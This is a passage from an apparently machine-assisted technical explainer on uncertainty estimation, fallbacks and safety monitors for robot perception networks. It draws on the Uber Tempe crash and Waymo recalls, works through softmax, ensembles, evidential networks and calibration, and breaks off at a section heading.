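# Uncertainty estimation, fallback behaviour and interpretability as safety safeguards in autonomous robots

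## What are the three safeguards, and where do they sit in a robot?

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings and choose their movements without a person constantly steering them. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include delivery robots, drones, walking machines and some robot arms. Many of them interpret sensor data with deep neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from many examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. These networks usually work well, but they can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

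Engineers commonly propose three safeguards against such failures. Uncertainty estimation gives a measure of how much to rely on the network's output. A fallback is a simpler or more cautious behaviour that takes over when the normal one becomes unreliable. An interpretability layer shows the robot's decisions in a form people can inspect, such as a heat map over the camera image or a written reason.

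### From sensors to movement

A traditional robot runs a chain of separate programs. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates where the things in it will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes this chain in unusual detail for an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried one lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras. The perception software combined their data and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Prediction depended on the label. The software predicted that a "vehicle" in a traffic lane would keep moving along that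 lane, and treated an "other" as standing still. The planner then steered around the predicted paths, so no later step corrected a wrong label.

Newer systems often merge the links. In end-to-end driving, engineers train a single system to make its final output, usually a short trajectory for the car to follow, as good as possible. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most such systems still contain recognisable intermediate products, such as maps of occupied space. They also warn that it may be unclear which component is responsible when a merged system performs well, and that debugging a failure can be harder than in a modular chain.

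The safeguards attach to this chain at different places. Uncertainty estimation usually sits in or beside the perception network. The fallback sits further down, where it can replace the planner's output or take over the controls. An interpretability layer can draw on any link, and it sends its output outside the chain to a person or another program.

### Why a network's output needs checking

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons not to trust a perception network's output without checking it.

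The network cannot be proved correct because it has no written specification to check it against. Engineers use learning in the first place because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a pedestrian. For an industrial robot with a laser scanner, by contrast, "do not hit anyone" translates into a rule that the distance to the nearest obstacle must exceed the braking distance, and a simple program can check that rule continuously.

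The network is also opaque, because an engineer cannot tell from its millions of internal numbers why it produced a given label. No test programme can cover every input, because the number of possible images is practically unlimited.

The last reason is overconfidence, which makes a network's own score a poor guide to whether it is right. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose categories do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct label to choose, but it can still label the dog's pixels as something else.

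### One chain across one road

Suppose a driverless car turns into a side road at dusk, where someone has strung a chain between two posts. The chain is thin and hangs in mid-air, few of the training images showed anything like it, and the car's perception network classifies the road as open.

Uncertainty estimation should produce low confidence for that part of the scene. The fallback should then slow the car, stop it or call for a human. An interpretability layer should let people see, at the time or afterwards, what the car's software registered where the chain hung and how it used that information. These are separate jobs, and a robot can do any one of them well and the others badly.

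Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 1,212 driverless systems whose software had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The filing lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS is the automated driving system). A car that never registered a chain needs a better detector or a better alarm, while one that registered it and drove on needs a different planner. Engineers need a usable account of each collision to tell which of these happened.

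### Noticing and reacting are one mechanism

A safety monitor tracks the robot during operation and raises an alarm when an output looks unsafe to rely on. Some monitors use uncertainty estimates, while others compare the incoming image with the training images or check successive outputs for contradictions.

Ferreira and colleagues break the design of a monitor into five questions: which threats it should cover, what exactly it must guarantee, how it detects trouble, what the robot does then, and how anyone knows that the monitor works. Most of the research addresses detection. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies have the monitor raise a flag but don't examine how the robot should react to it. This omission matters for safety because neither an alarm nor a fallback protects anyone unless the alarm triggers the fallback.

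Some recent robots combine uncertainty estimation with a fallback. *PROOF* (2026) describes a legged robot that walks with the help of a depth camera. Its network estimates the terrain and outputs a variance, a number that grows when the camera image is ambiguous or corrupted. When the variance is high, the robot switches to a way of walking that it learned without vision. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a flying robot arm that works semi-autonomously while confidence in its perception is high and otherwise passes control to a human operator, who uses a force-feedback device. According to the review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025), one of the main weaknesses of service robots is that they often cannot estimate confidence in their own decisions.

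*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from a programme at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference, pairs monitoring during operation with a safe fallback rather than relying on testing before release. It notes that tests and proofs hold only under assumptions, which worn sensors, new surroundings or unexpected human behaviour can break once the robot is in use.

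In the Tempe crash, the Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four and a half seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, first between vehicle and "other", then between "other" and bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Such repeated changes are a warning sign, and some of the monitors that Ferreira and colleagues survey check for this inconsistency. In the Uber software, the changes made matters worse because each one discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that she was walking into the car's path.

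The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, without alerting the operator, while it verified the hazard or waited for her to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the design still ruled out hard braking because it could only reduce the impact, not prevent the collision. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph. The system relied on the operator as its fallback, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

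A simpler reaction might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of that braking, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### Accounting works through somebody else

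The Tempe car also logged each label, predicted path and planned action, which investigators used to build a timeline accurate to a tenth of a second. These logs were useful only after the car had hit the pedestrian. They helped the NTSB identify which design choices had mattered, and Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

An explanation improves safety only if a person or another program uses it. This is true during operation too, when a remote supervisor might read a warning and intervene, or a planner might treat a doubtful detection with more caution. The value of an interpretability layer therefore depends on whether its output is true, arrives in time and is acted on.

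Interpretability and monitoring can overlap. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a monitor based on fuzzy logic (rules that allow degrees of truth) that both explains when perception becomes unreliable and raises alarms while the car drives. When used to raise alarms, it has to meet the same standard as any other alarm.

### False alarms, missed failures and availability

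A monitor can go wrong by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by raising none when something fails (a missed failure). Missed failures reduce safety, while false alarms mostly reduce availability, the share of time the robot can do its job without a safeguard stopping or restricting it.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost. The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. The full version weights each error by its consequences, because overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than overlooking one in the road. The simplest version counts every error equally, so the measures reduce to proportions of images.

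Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the simple version to a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They put three monitors in series. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, one compared properties such as brightness with the training images, and one looked for unusual values inside the network. The test set held 2,212 synthetic images. Scaled to 1,000 images, the results were these:

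| | Monitors reject | Monitors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 97 | 105 |
| Network right | 311 | 487 |

The monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 images, and about three in four of those rejections were false alarms. The error rate among the accepted images was about 18% (105 of 592), only slightly below the 20% rate without a monitor. Better figures are surely possible, because the monitors were deliberately simple and the standard for a correct detection was strict. Still, Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for safety-critical use.

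A monitor that rejects everything misses no failures, but it also keeps the robot from doing any work. The share of failures a monitor catches therefore means little unless its false-alarm rate is also reported. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may itself be dangerous on a motorway, so a false alarm there can make the robot less safe as well as interrupt its work.

### The conditions a robot is built for

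Limiting where a robot goes can reduce the burden on its monitor. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the engineering association SAE, which includes restrictions on place, environment and time of day. Uber's domain in Tempe covered pre-mapped routes at speeds of up to 45 mph, by day or night, but excluded heavy rain and snow.

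A domain is useful only if the robot stays in it. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, by itself or by handing over to a driver. Operators can also shrink the domain when they learn of a weakness, which trades availability for safety. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to the public recall notice from the regulator, NHTSA (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software remedy.

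The network can still be wrong when the robot is inside the domain. The robot may encounter the chain across the side road on a mapped street, in fine weather, while travelling at a permitted speed.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

How much a safeguard appears to help depends on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, the robot's software runs on recorded data, so its output doesn't affect what happens next. A closed-loop test runs in a simulator or on a real road, where the robot's actions do have an effect. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of planners' trajectories on recordings did not predict how well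 they drove.

Testing a planner on recorded data hides the tension between safety and availability, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* (2026), a collection of driving scenes from motorway work zones, tested two planners in a reactive simulator instead. Their overall scores were almost equal, but one got further by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions.

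The limitation is even more serious for a monitor and its fallback. A recording can show that an alarm would have gone off before the chain, but not whether the car would have stopped in time, or how the driver behind would have reacted when it braked for a shadow. The runway test was open-loop in this sense because each image stood alone. Rejecting an image lost only that image, whereas on a real approach it might have prevented the landing. Closed-loop simulation can be used to study more of these outcomes, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's match to the road.

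## How does a perception network estimate its own uncertainty?

A perception network's uncertainty can come from the sensor data or from gaps in its training. In the side road at dusk, the chain may fill only a few dark pixels against dark tarmac, so that no amount of training would let a network identify it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the sensor data. The chain may also be clearly visible but unlike anything in the training images. This creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more training data could reduce.

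The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies: a better camera or a closer look helps with the dark pixels, while collecting pictures of chains helps with the unfamiliar object. Neither kind can be measured directly from a network, so each method below computes a number that should rise with one or both.

### One network, one answer

A classifier computes a raw score z for every class on its list. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

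p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all classes j

Engineers use the largest softmax probability as the confidence, or they compute the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Both measures require little extra computation because the classifier already computes the softmax.

Its weakness is that only the differences between the raw scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 8, 5 and 4 for "road", "car" and "pedestrian" give "road" 94%, and so do scores of 1, −2 and −3. Low scores for every class can therefore produce as much confidence as a high score for one. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed classes, even when none of them is right, as with the dog in the Cityscapes example.

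When the output is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, there is no softmax. Engineers can instead give the network a second output, a variance σ², next to its prediction μ. They train both with the Gaussian likelihood loss, where y is the true value:

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A large variance shrinks the first term of the loss but raises the second. If a prediction is 2 metres off, the loss is 2.0 for a predicted standard deviation σ of 1 metre, 1.2 for 2 metres and 2.3 for 10 metres. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error, so the network learns where its errors are large without needing uncertainty labels in the training data.

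The network needs one more output. Researchers have also applied the same loss to robot actions. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) shows that engineers can add the variance to an already trained generative model by fine-tuning it. *LM-X* (2026) uses the loss in a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and text and produces robot actions.

A learned variance mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. It is itself a prediction learned from the same data, and nothing in the loss makes it grow on inputs unlike that data. *LM-X* states that its variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty and gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs.

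### Several answers to the same image

To expose epistemic uncertainty, engineers can vary the network and see whether the answer changes. The cheapest version uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally the engineers turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network M times and take the mean and variance of the M answers:

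mean = (1/M) Σ y(m), variance = (1/M) Σ (y(m) − mean)²

In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) applied this to a simulated drone that flies through gates. The perception network processed each camera image 32 times, and each result went to five separately trained controllers, giving 160 predictions per movement. The drone passed more gates than the same drone without dropout in its perception network (an average of 19.8 against 17.7 on the easier tracks), but its uncertainty estimates matched its errors less well.

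Dropout needs only one set of weights, but M passes take M times as long as one unless they run in parallel. The spread also depends on how many units engineers choose to switch off. The method suits only networks trained with dropout, which rules out many large pretrained robot models.

A deep ensemble replaces the random switching with separate networks. Engineers train M copies from different random starting points, average their probabilities and split the entropy of the average into two parts:

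total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is called the mutual information. It is zero when all members of the ensemble give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities indicate high uncertainty.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pedestrian probabilities | all 0.5 | half 0.99, half 0.01 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
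| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

In case A, every member's output is uncertain because the image is ambiguous, as it might be with a blurred figure in fog. In case B, every member's output is nearly certain, but the members disagree because the training data left room for opposite answers. The average alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Case B also shows why running several networks helps, since a car with only one would have an even chance of getting the 0.01 and driving on with 99% confidence that nobody was there.

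An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per image. But its members learn from the same data with the same training method, and Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions. If no training image contained a chain across a road, all five networks may label the chain as open road, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

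### Evidence in place of probabilities

Evidential networks aim to get the same information from a single pass. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e(k) ≥ 0 for each of K classes. In the standard version, the rest is arithmetic:

α(k) = e(k) + 1, S = Σ α(k), p(k) = α(k)/S, u = K/S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The score u is its uncertainty. With two classes and no evidence, both α values are 1, the pedestrian probability is 0.5 and u is 1. With 98 units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5 but u falls to about 0.01. In principle, the network can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from plenty of evenly balanced evidence. Softmax cannot do this because it discards the overall strength of the scores.

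*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the idea to numbers such as depth. The network outputs a prediction and three positive parameters, ν, α and β. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and dividing it by ν gives the epistemic variance.

An evidential network needs hardly more computation than an ordinary one, which explains much of its appeal for robots. However, it can fail to learn from training examples to which it assigns zero evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds a training term intended to fix this. A more serious objection is that u may not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Researchers have been divided on this since 2022.

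### Distance from the training data

Another approach looks at the input instead of the answer. Before its final layer, a network has condensed the image into a list of numbers called features. If the features of a new image lie far from those of every training image, the network is working on unfamiliar ground. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it:

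D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the vector of new features, μ is the mean for a class and Σ is the covariance of the training features. The score is the distance to the nearest class.

Keller and colleagues use a smoother version that compares the new input with each stored training example. The similarity between two inputs, k, is 1 if they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The uncertainty is:

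u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

The vector k(z) holds the similarities between the new input and the stored examples, K holds the similarities among those examples, and λ is a small constant. With one stored example, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), which is almost 0 when the input matches the example and almost 1 when it is far away. Adding an example lowers the score for nearby inputs, as epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data. Engineers can add this method to a trained network without retraining it. Scoring a new input requires only the features the network has already computed and a comparison with the stored examples.

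Distance methods fail when the features omit the information needed to tell an unfamiliar object from familiar ones. Training a network only to separate road from pavement does not teach it to distinguish a chain from the tarmac behind it, so the network may give both nearly the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse. They can counter it by limiting how much each layer shrinks the distances between inputs, but this requires retraining the network.

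Tuning can also inflate a distance method's test results. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the Mahalanobis method was the best of 18 at detecting corrupted photographs. However, it was the only one tuned on corruptions of that strength, and its lead disappeared when the strength changed.

Even a perfect novelty score measures only how unfamiliar an input is, not how dangerous it is. Keller and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot's camera images, instructions and surroundings. Among the disturbances that their score detected almost perfectly, some reduced task success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Certain changes to the scene reduced task success by about 40 points but raised the score only moderately.

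### Predicting the error directly

Loss prediction skips the theory of where uncertainty comes from. Engineers train a second network, often a small attachment that reads the first one's features, to predict how wrong the first one will be. Its output u(x) should match the first network's actual loss, for instance by minimising:

(u(x) − loss of the first network on x)²

For classifiers, a variant predicts the probability that the chosen label is correct. The only addition at run time is one small network. RiskMonitor, a safety monitor discussed in a later section, uses this approach.

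The second network can learn only from errors that the first one has made. A large network makes few errors on its own training data, so engineers need separate labelled data on which it fails. For robots, collecting such data may mean broken objects or collisions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, object to failure detectors of this sort because collecting failed runs on real machines can be unsafe and costly. The second network is also learned, so it can be confidently wrong about the first network's errors, and nothing forces it to give a high error estimate for an input unlike all its training examples.

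### Boxes, pixels and depth

Most of these formulas assume one answer per image, but a robot's perception network produces many. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with class probabilities and four numbers for its position and size. Softmax gives the uncertainty about what the object is, and a learned variance on each of the four numbers gives the uncertainty about where its edges are. Ensembles are harder to use because their members may output different numbers of boxes in different places. Before the software can compare these boxes, it has to decide which ones refer to the same object, usually by how much they overlap.

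Uncertainty is harder to estimate for an object the detector misses than for one it mislabels. Detectors discard candidate boxes whose scores fall below a threshold. If no candidate for an object survives, there is no box, and so no class probability or variance to inspect. The output is the same as if the object were not there. A monitor that checks only the boxes can therefore catch a car labelled as a van, but not a pedestrian the detector missed.

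To cover missed objects, uncertainty must be estimated for something that exists whether or not the detector finds anything, such as a pixel, a cell in a map of the surroundings or the whole image. An ensemble can reveal some missed objects, because a box drawn by only one of five members is a warning. If all five miss the object, their outputs agree and there is no warning.

Networks that label every pixel avoid the gap, since the pixels where the chain hangs have an entropy even when their label is "road". But the entropies are hard to summarise. An image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels yields two million of them, and a chain covering 2,000 pixels accounts for only a thousandth of the values, so an alarm set on the average may miss it. An alarm set on the maximum may go off at every kerb, because entropy also tends to be high along the outlines of ordinary objects, where even people would disagree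 about which pixel belongs to what.

Each pixel in a depth map holds a distance, so a learned variance suits it well. The legged robot in *PROOF* uses one for its terrain estimate. But the Gaussian loss assumes a single most likely value. A pixel at the edge of the chain may show the chain at 8 metres or the road behind it at 40. If the two are equally likely, the best single Gaussian has its centre at 24 metres, where there is nothing, and a standard deviation of 16 metres. A planner that ignores the variance would put the obstacle in the wrong place.

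### Sequences of robot actions

Vision-language-action models output movements. SmolVLA, the small model that Keller and colleagues studied, produces 50 steps at a time, with seven numbers in each. Some models output actions as a sequence of symbols, as a chatbot does with words, and each symbol has a probability. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes the entropy of these symbols, and a related measure of how improbable the chosen ones were, as common confidence signals. It also describes ensembles as often impractical for models this large.

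Many newer models use flow matching, which doesn't produce such probabilities. It starts with random numbers and changes them step by step until they form a plausible sequence of actions. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next change.

One option is to generate several action sequences from different random numbers and measure how much they vary. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) takes the standard deviation of the hand's movement across the samples, averaged over the few actions the robot will carry out before planning again. If this value exceeds a threshold, the system examines part of the image more closely. The samples share the processing of the image and the instruction, which reduces the computation needed.

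Samples can also spread widely because the robot has more than one good plan, such as reaching round a cup from the left or the right. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this with a local measure of whether the velocities pull nearby points together around the sequence the robot is generating. Strong contraction indicates low uncertainty about that plan, even if another plan was available.

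Both measures leave the network's weights as they are, so they largely reflect variety in the actions and say less about gaps in training. Römer and colleagues therefore compare the velocities of separately trained models that start from the same random numbers:

score = average of s/(1 − s) · ‖v(i) − v(j)‖² over all pairs of models i, j and all steps s

The time s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), so later disagreements weigh more. The formula follows from the ensemble split above. Römer and colleagues show that the average difference between the models' action distributions is approximately an upper limit on the disagreement term, and that it can be estimated from the velocities without computing the probability of each action sequence, which would be far too slow.

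In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) estimate uncertainty without training a second model. They make small random changes to some of the model's weights, keep its random starting numbers fixed, and measure how much the actions vary across five versions. On 12 sets of altered tasks in simulation, a failed run had a higher variance score than a successful one 87% of the time on average, compared with 81% when they varied the starting numbers instead, which supports varying the network.

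However, the size of the random changes must be chosen carefully. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a real arm. At 0.3, the real arm's score did worse than guessing in a trial of 30 runs.

Keller and colleagues compared their distance score with the method of Römer and colleagues on ten simulated household tasks. The distance score took 0.8 minutes of GPU time to score 500 starting situations, against 38.8 minutes for a pair of models. The two scores ranked the tasks by success rate about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match). But simply counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, so the test mainly measured how well a score recognised which tasks the training data covered. Within a task, the two scores agreed only weakly on how to rank situations, and the outcomes were too noisy to show which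 score was better.

The distance can also be computed separately for each part of a robot's input. Keller and colleagues gave one score to each of two cameras, one to the instruction and one to the robot's readings of its own state, including its hand position. Blacking out the wrist camera raised that camera's score and left the other three unchanged. An instruction naming objects that were not in the scene raised none of the four, because the words and the scene were each familiar. But scores computed from the features after the network had combined its inputs did rise. These tests used a single model in simulation.

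### Can the two kinds be told apart?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether splitting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic terms separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and the networks learn less about them, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

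*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports similar coupling in networks that label pixels. It also reports that epistemic estimates can shrink towards zero in large networks, so that total uncertainty tracks the aleatoric part. This problem could get worse as models grow.

Other critics think the definitions are at fault. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider an extreme form of case B, in which only two models remain plausible, one giving a probability of 0 and the other 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum, because the data have ruled out all the others. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how many similar examples there were.

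Aleatoric uncertainty is no more stable, because it depends on which sensors the robot has. The chain's dark pixels are ambiguous in a camera image, but a lidar might resolve them, so adding a sensor can shrink the "irreducible" part. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

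Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be badly wrong. By this estimate, more training images would remove 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty in case B. But if those images turned out to be ambiguous, all the members might move to 0.5, as in case A. The disagreement would then be gone, but the total entropy would still be 1 bit.

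Defenders of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty reply that the usual formulas are to blame and that better designs can separate the two. Mucsányi and colleagues themselves found one promising pair of estimates, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters, and trains the epistemic one on reducible prediction errors and the aleatoric one on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between them on five benchmarks without loss of accuracy. *HybridFlow* (2025) had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the methods it compared on three numerical datasets.

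In *Structural Separation*, the aleatoric score followed ambiguity in the labels, while the epistemic score responded more to errors and scarce data. This is stronger evidence of separation than low correlation between the scores alone, since two random scores would also have low correlation. Training a network this way requires a record of which examples people find ambiguous, which robot datasets often lack.

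The dispute matters less for a safety monitor, because cases A and B both give good reason to slow down and the total entropy is enough to show it. The distinction matters more afterwards, when engineers must decide whether to collect more images or fit a better sensor.

### Do evidential networks measure what they claim to?

The objection to evidential methods is more specific. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a broad family of these methods it does not. Training pushes the network's output towards a fixed target:

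α(k) = 1 + (1/λ) · true probability of class k

Engineers choose the constant λ, and the formula does not include the number of training examples. With two equally likely classes and λ = 0.01, both α values approach 51 and u approaches about 0.02, whether the network was trained on ten thousand images or ten million. In experiments, the epistemic score stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The aleatoric score, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ.

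In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for predictions of classes, counts and continuous numbers. They argue that the scores may show that one input is more unusual than another, but that the size of the number has no reliable meaning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) had earlier attributed the regression version's apparent success to how its uncertainties converge during training. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) cites this criticism as the reason for leaving evidential methods out of its comparison.

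Defenders of evidential deep learning have conceded some points. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the method from a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the evidence acts like a count of imaginary observations. They argue that u measures "distributional uncertainty", meaning doubt about the class probabilities for a given input when the network's weights are taken as fixed. They accept that this uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses an evidential network to model clicks on search results, makes the more modest claim that the method is a useful heuristic and a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty.

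That position is defensible for an alarm, which only has to give riskier inputs higher scores. Shen and colleagues agree that evidential networks can detect out-of-distribution inputs, and attribute the networks' good results to this. But u does not measure how much the network has left to learn, and it may not fall as a fleet of cars brings back more data. Shen and colleagues propose training many networks on different subsets of the data, then teaching one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. The robot still needs only one pass per image, but engineers once again have to train an ensemble.

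## How is an uncertainty score turned into an alarm, and what is guaranteed?

A safety monitor raises an alarm when the uncertainty score passes a threshold set by engineers. To choose the threshold well, they need to know how often the network is wrong at each score. Calibration adjusts the scores so that they can be read as probabilities. Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and uses held-out examples to find a threshold with a known error rate.

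### Measuring and correcting calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs with 80% confidence are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time were usually more confident than accurate, while a small network with a 1998 design was well calibrated.

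To check calibration, engineers sort test outputs into bins by confidence. For each bin, they plot the share of correct outputs against the average confidence, which gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over all bins b

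Here n(b) is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 200 average 60% and are right 50% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled examples. The scores of 8, 5 and 4 from the previous section gave "road" a probability of 94%, and with T = 2 they give it 74%. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation in which temperature scaling and a related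 method left networks less well calibrated than earlier reports had suggested.

For a robot, what matters is often whether the whole task succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compare a model's confidence before its first action with whether the robot then completes the task. In simulation, they found that confidence was systematically too high for some parts of a movement and too low for others. Nearly every training demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, for instance, but fewer include turning the wrist. They therefore correct each part separately with Platt scaling, which converts a confidence c into 1/(1 + exp(−(ac + b))), with a and b fitted to past successes and failures. Their method needs a model that assigns probabilities to its actions. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the probability of success from the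 model's internal features, so it also works for models that output continuous movements.

### Why good average calibration can hide dangerous errors

Suppose a network has 99% confidence in each of 10,000 scenes and is wrong in 100 of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But suppose also that 50 of the scenes contain a chain across the road, and the network is wrong in every one. Its 99% confidence is then about right only for the other scenes. The ECE misses this because all the scenes fall in the same bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, but this would not help here for the same reason.

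A score can have a low ECE without separating safe scenes from unsafe ones. If a robot fails in 1 of every 10,000 frames, a monitor that outputs a failure probability of 0.01% for every frame is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its output is the same whether or not the robot fails. Zollo and Zemel therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score improves with better calibration and with better separation of successes from failures.

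Recalibration does not make a poor score better at finding failures. Platt scaling changes what the score means but normally keeps scores in the same order, so any threshold on the corrected score selects the same scenes as some threshold on the original.

### Setting a threshold from costs

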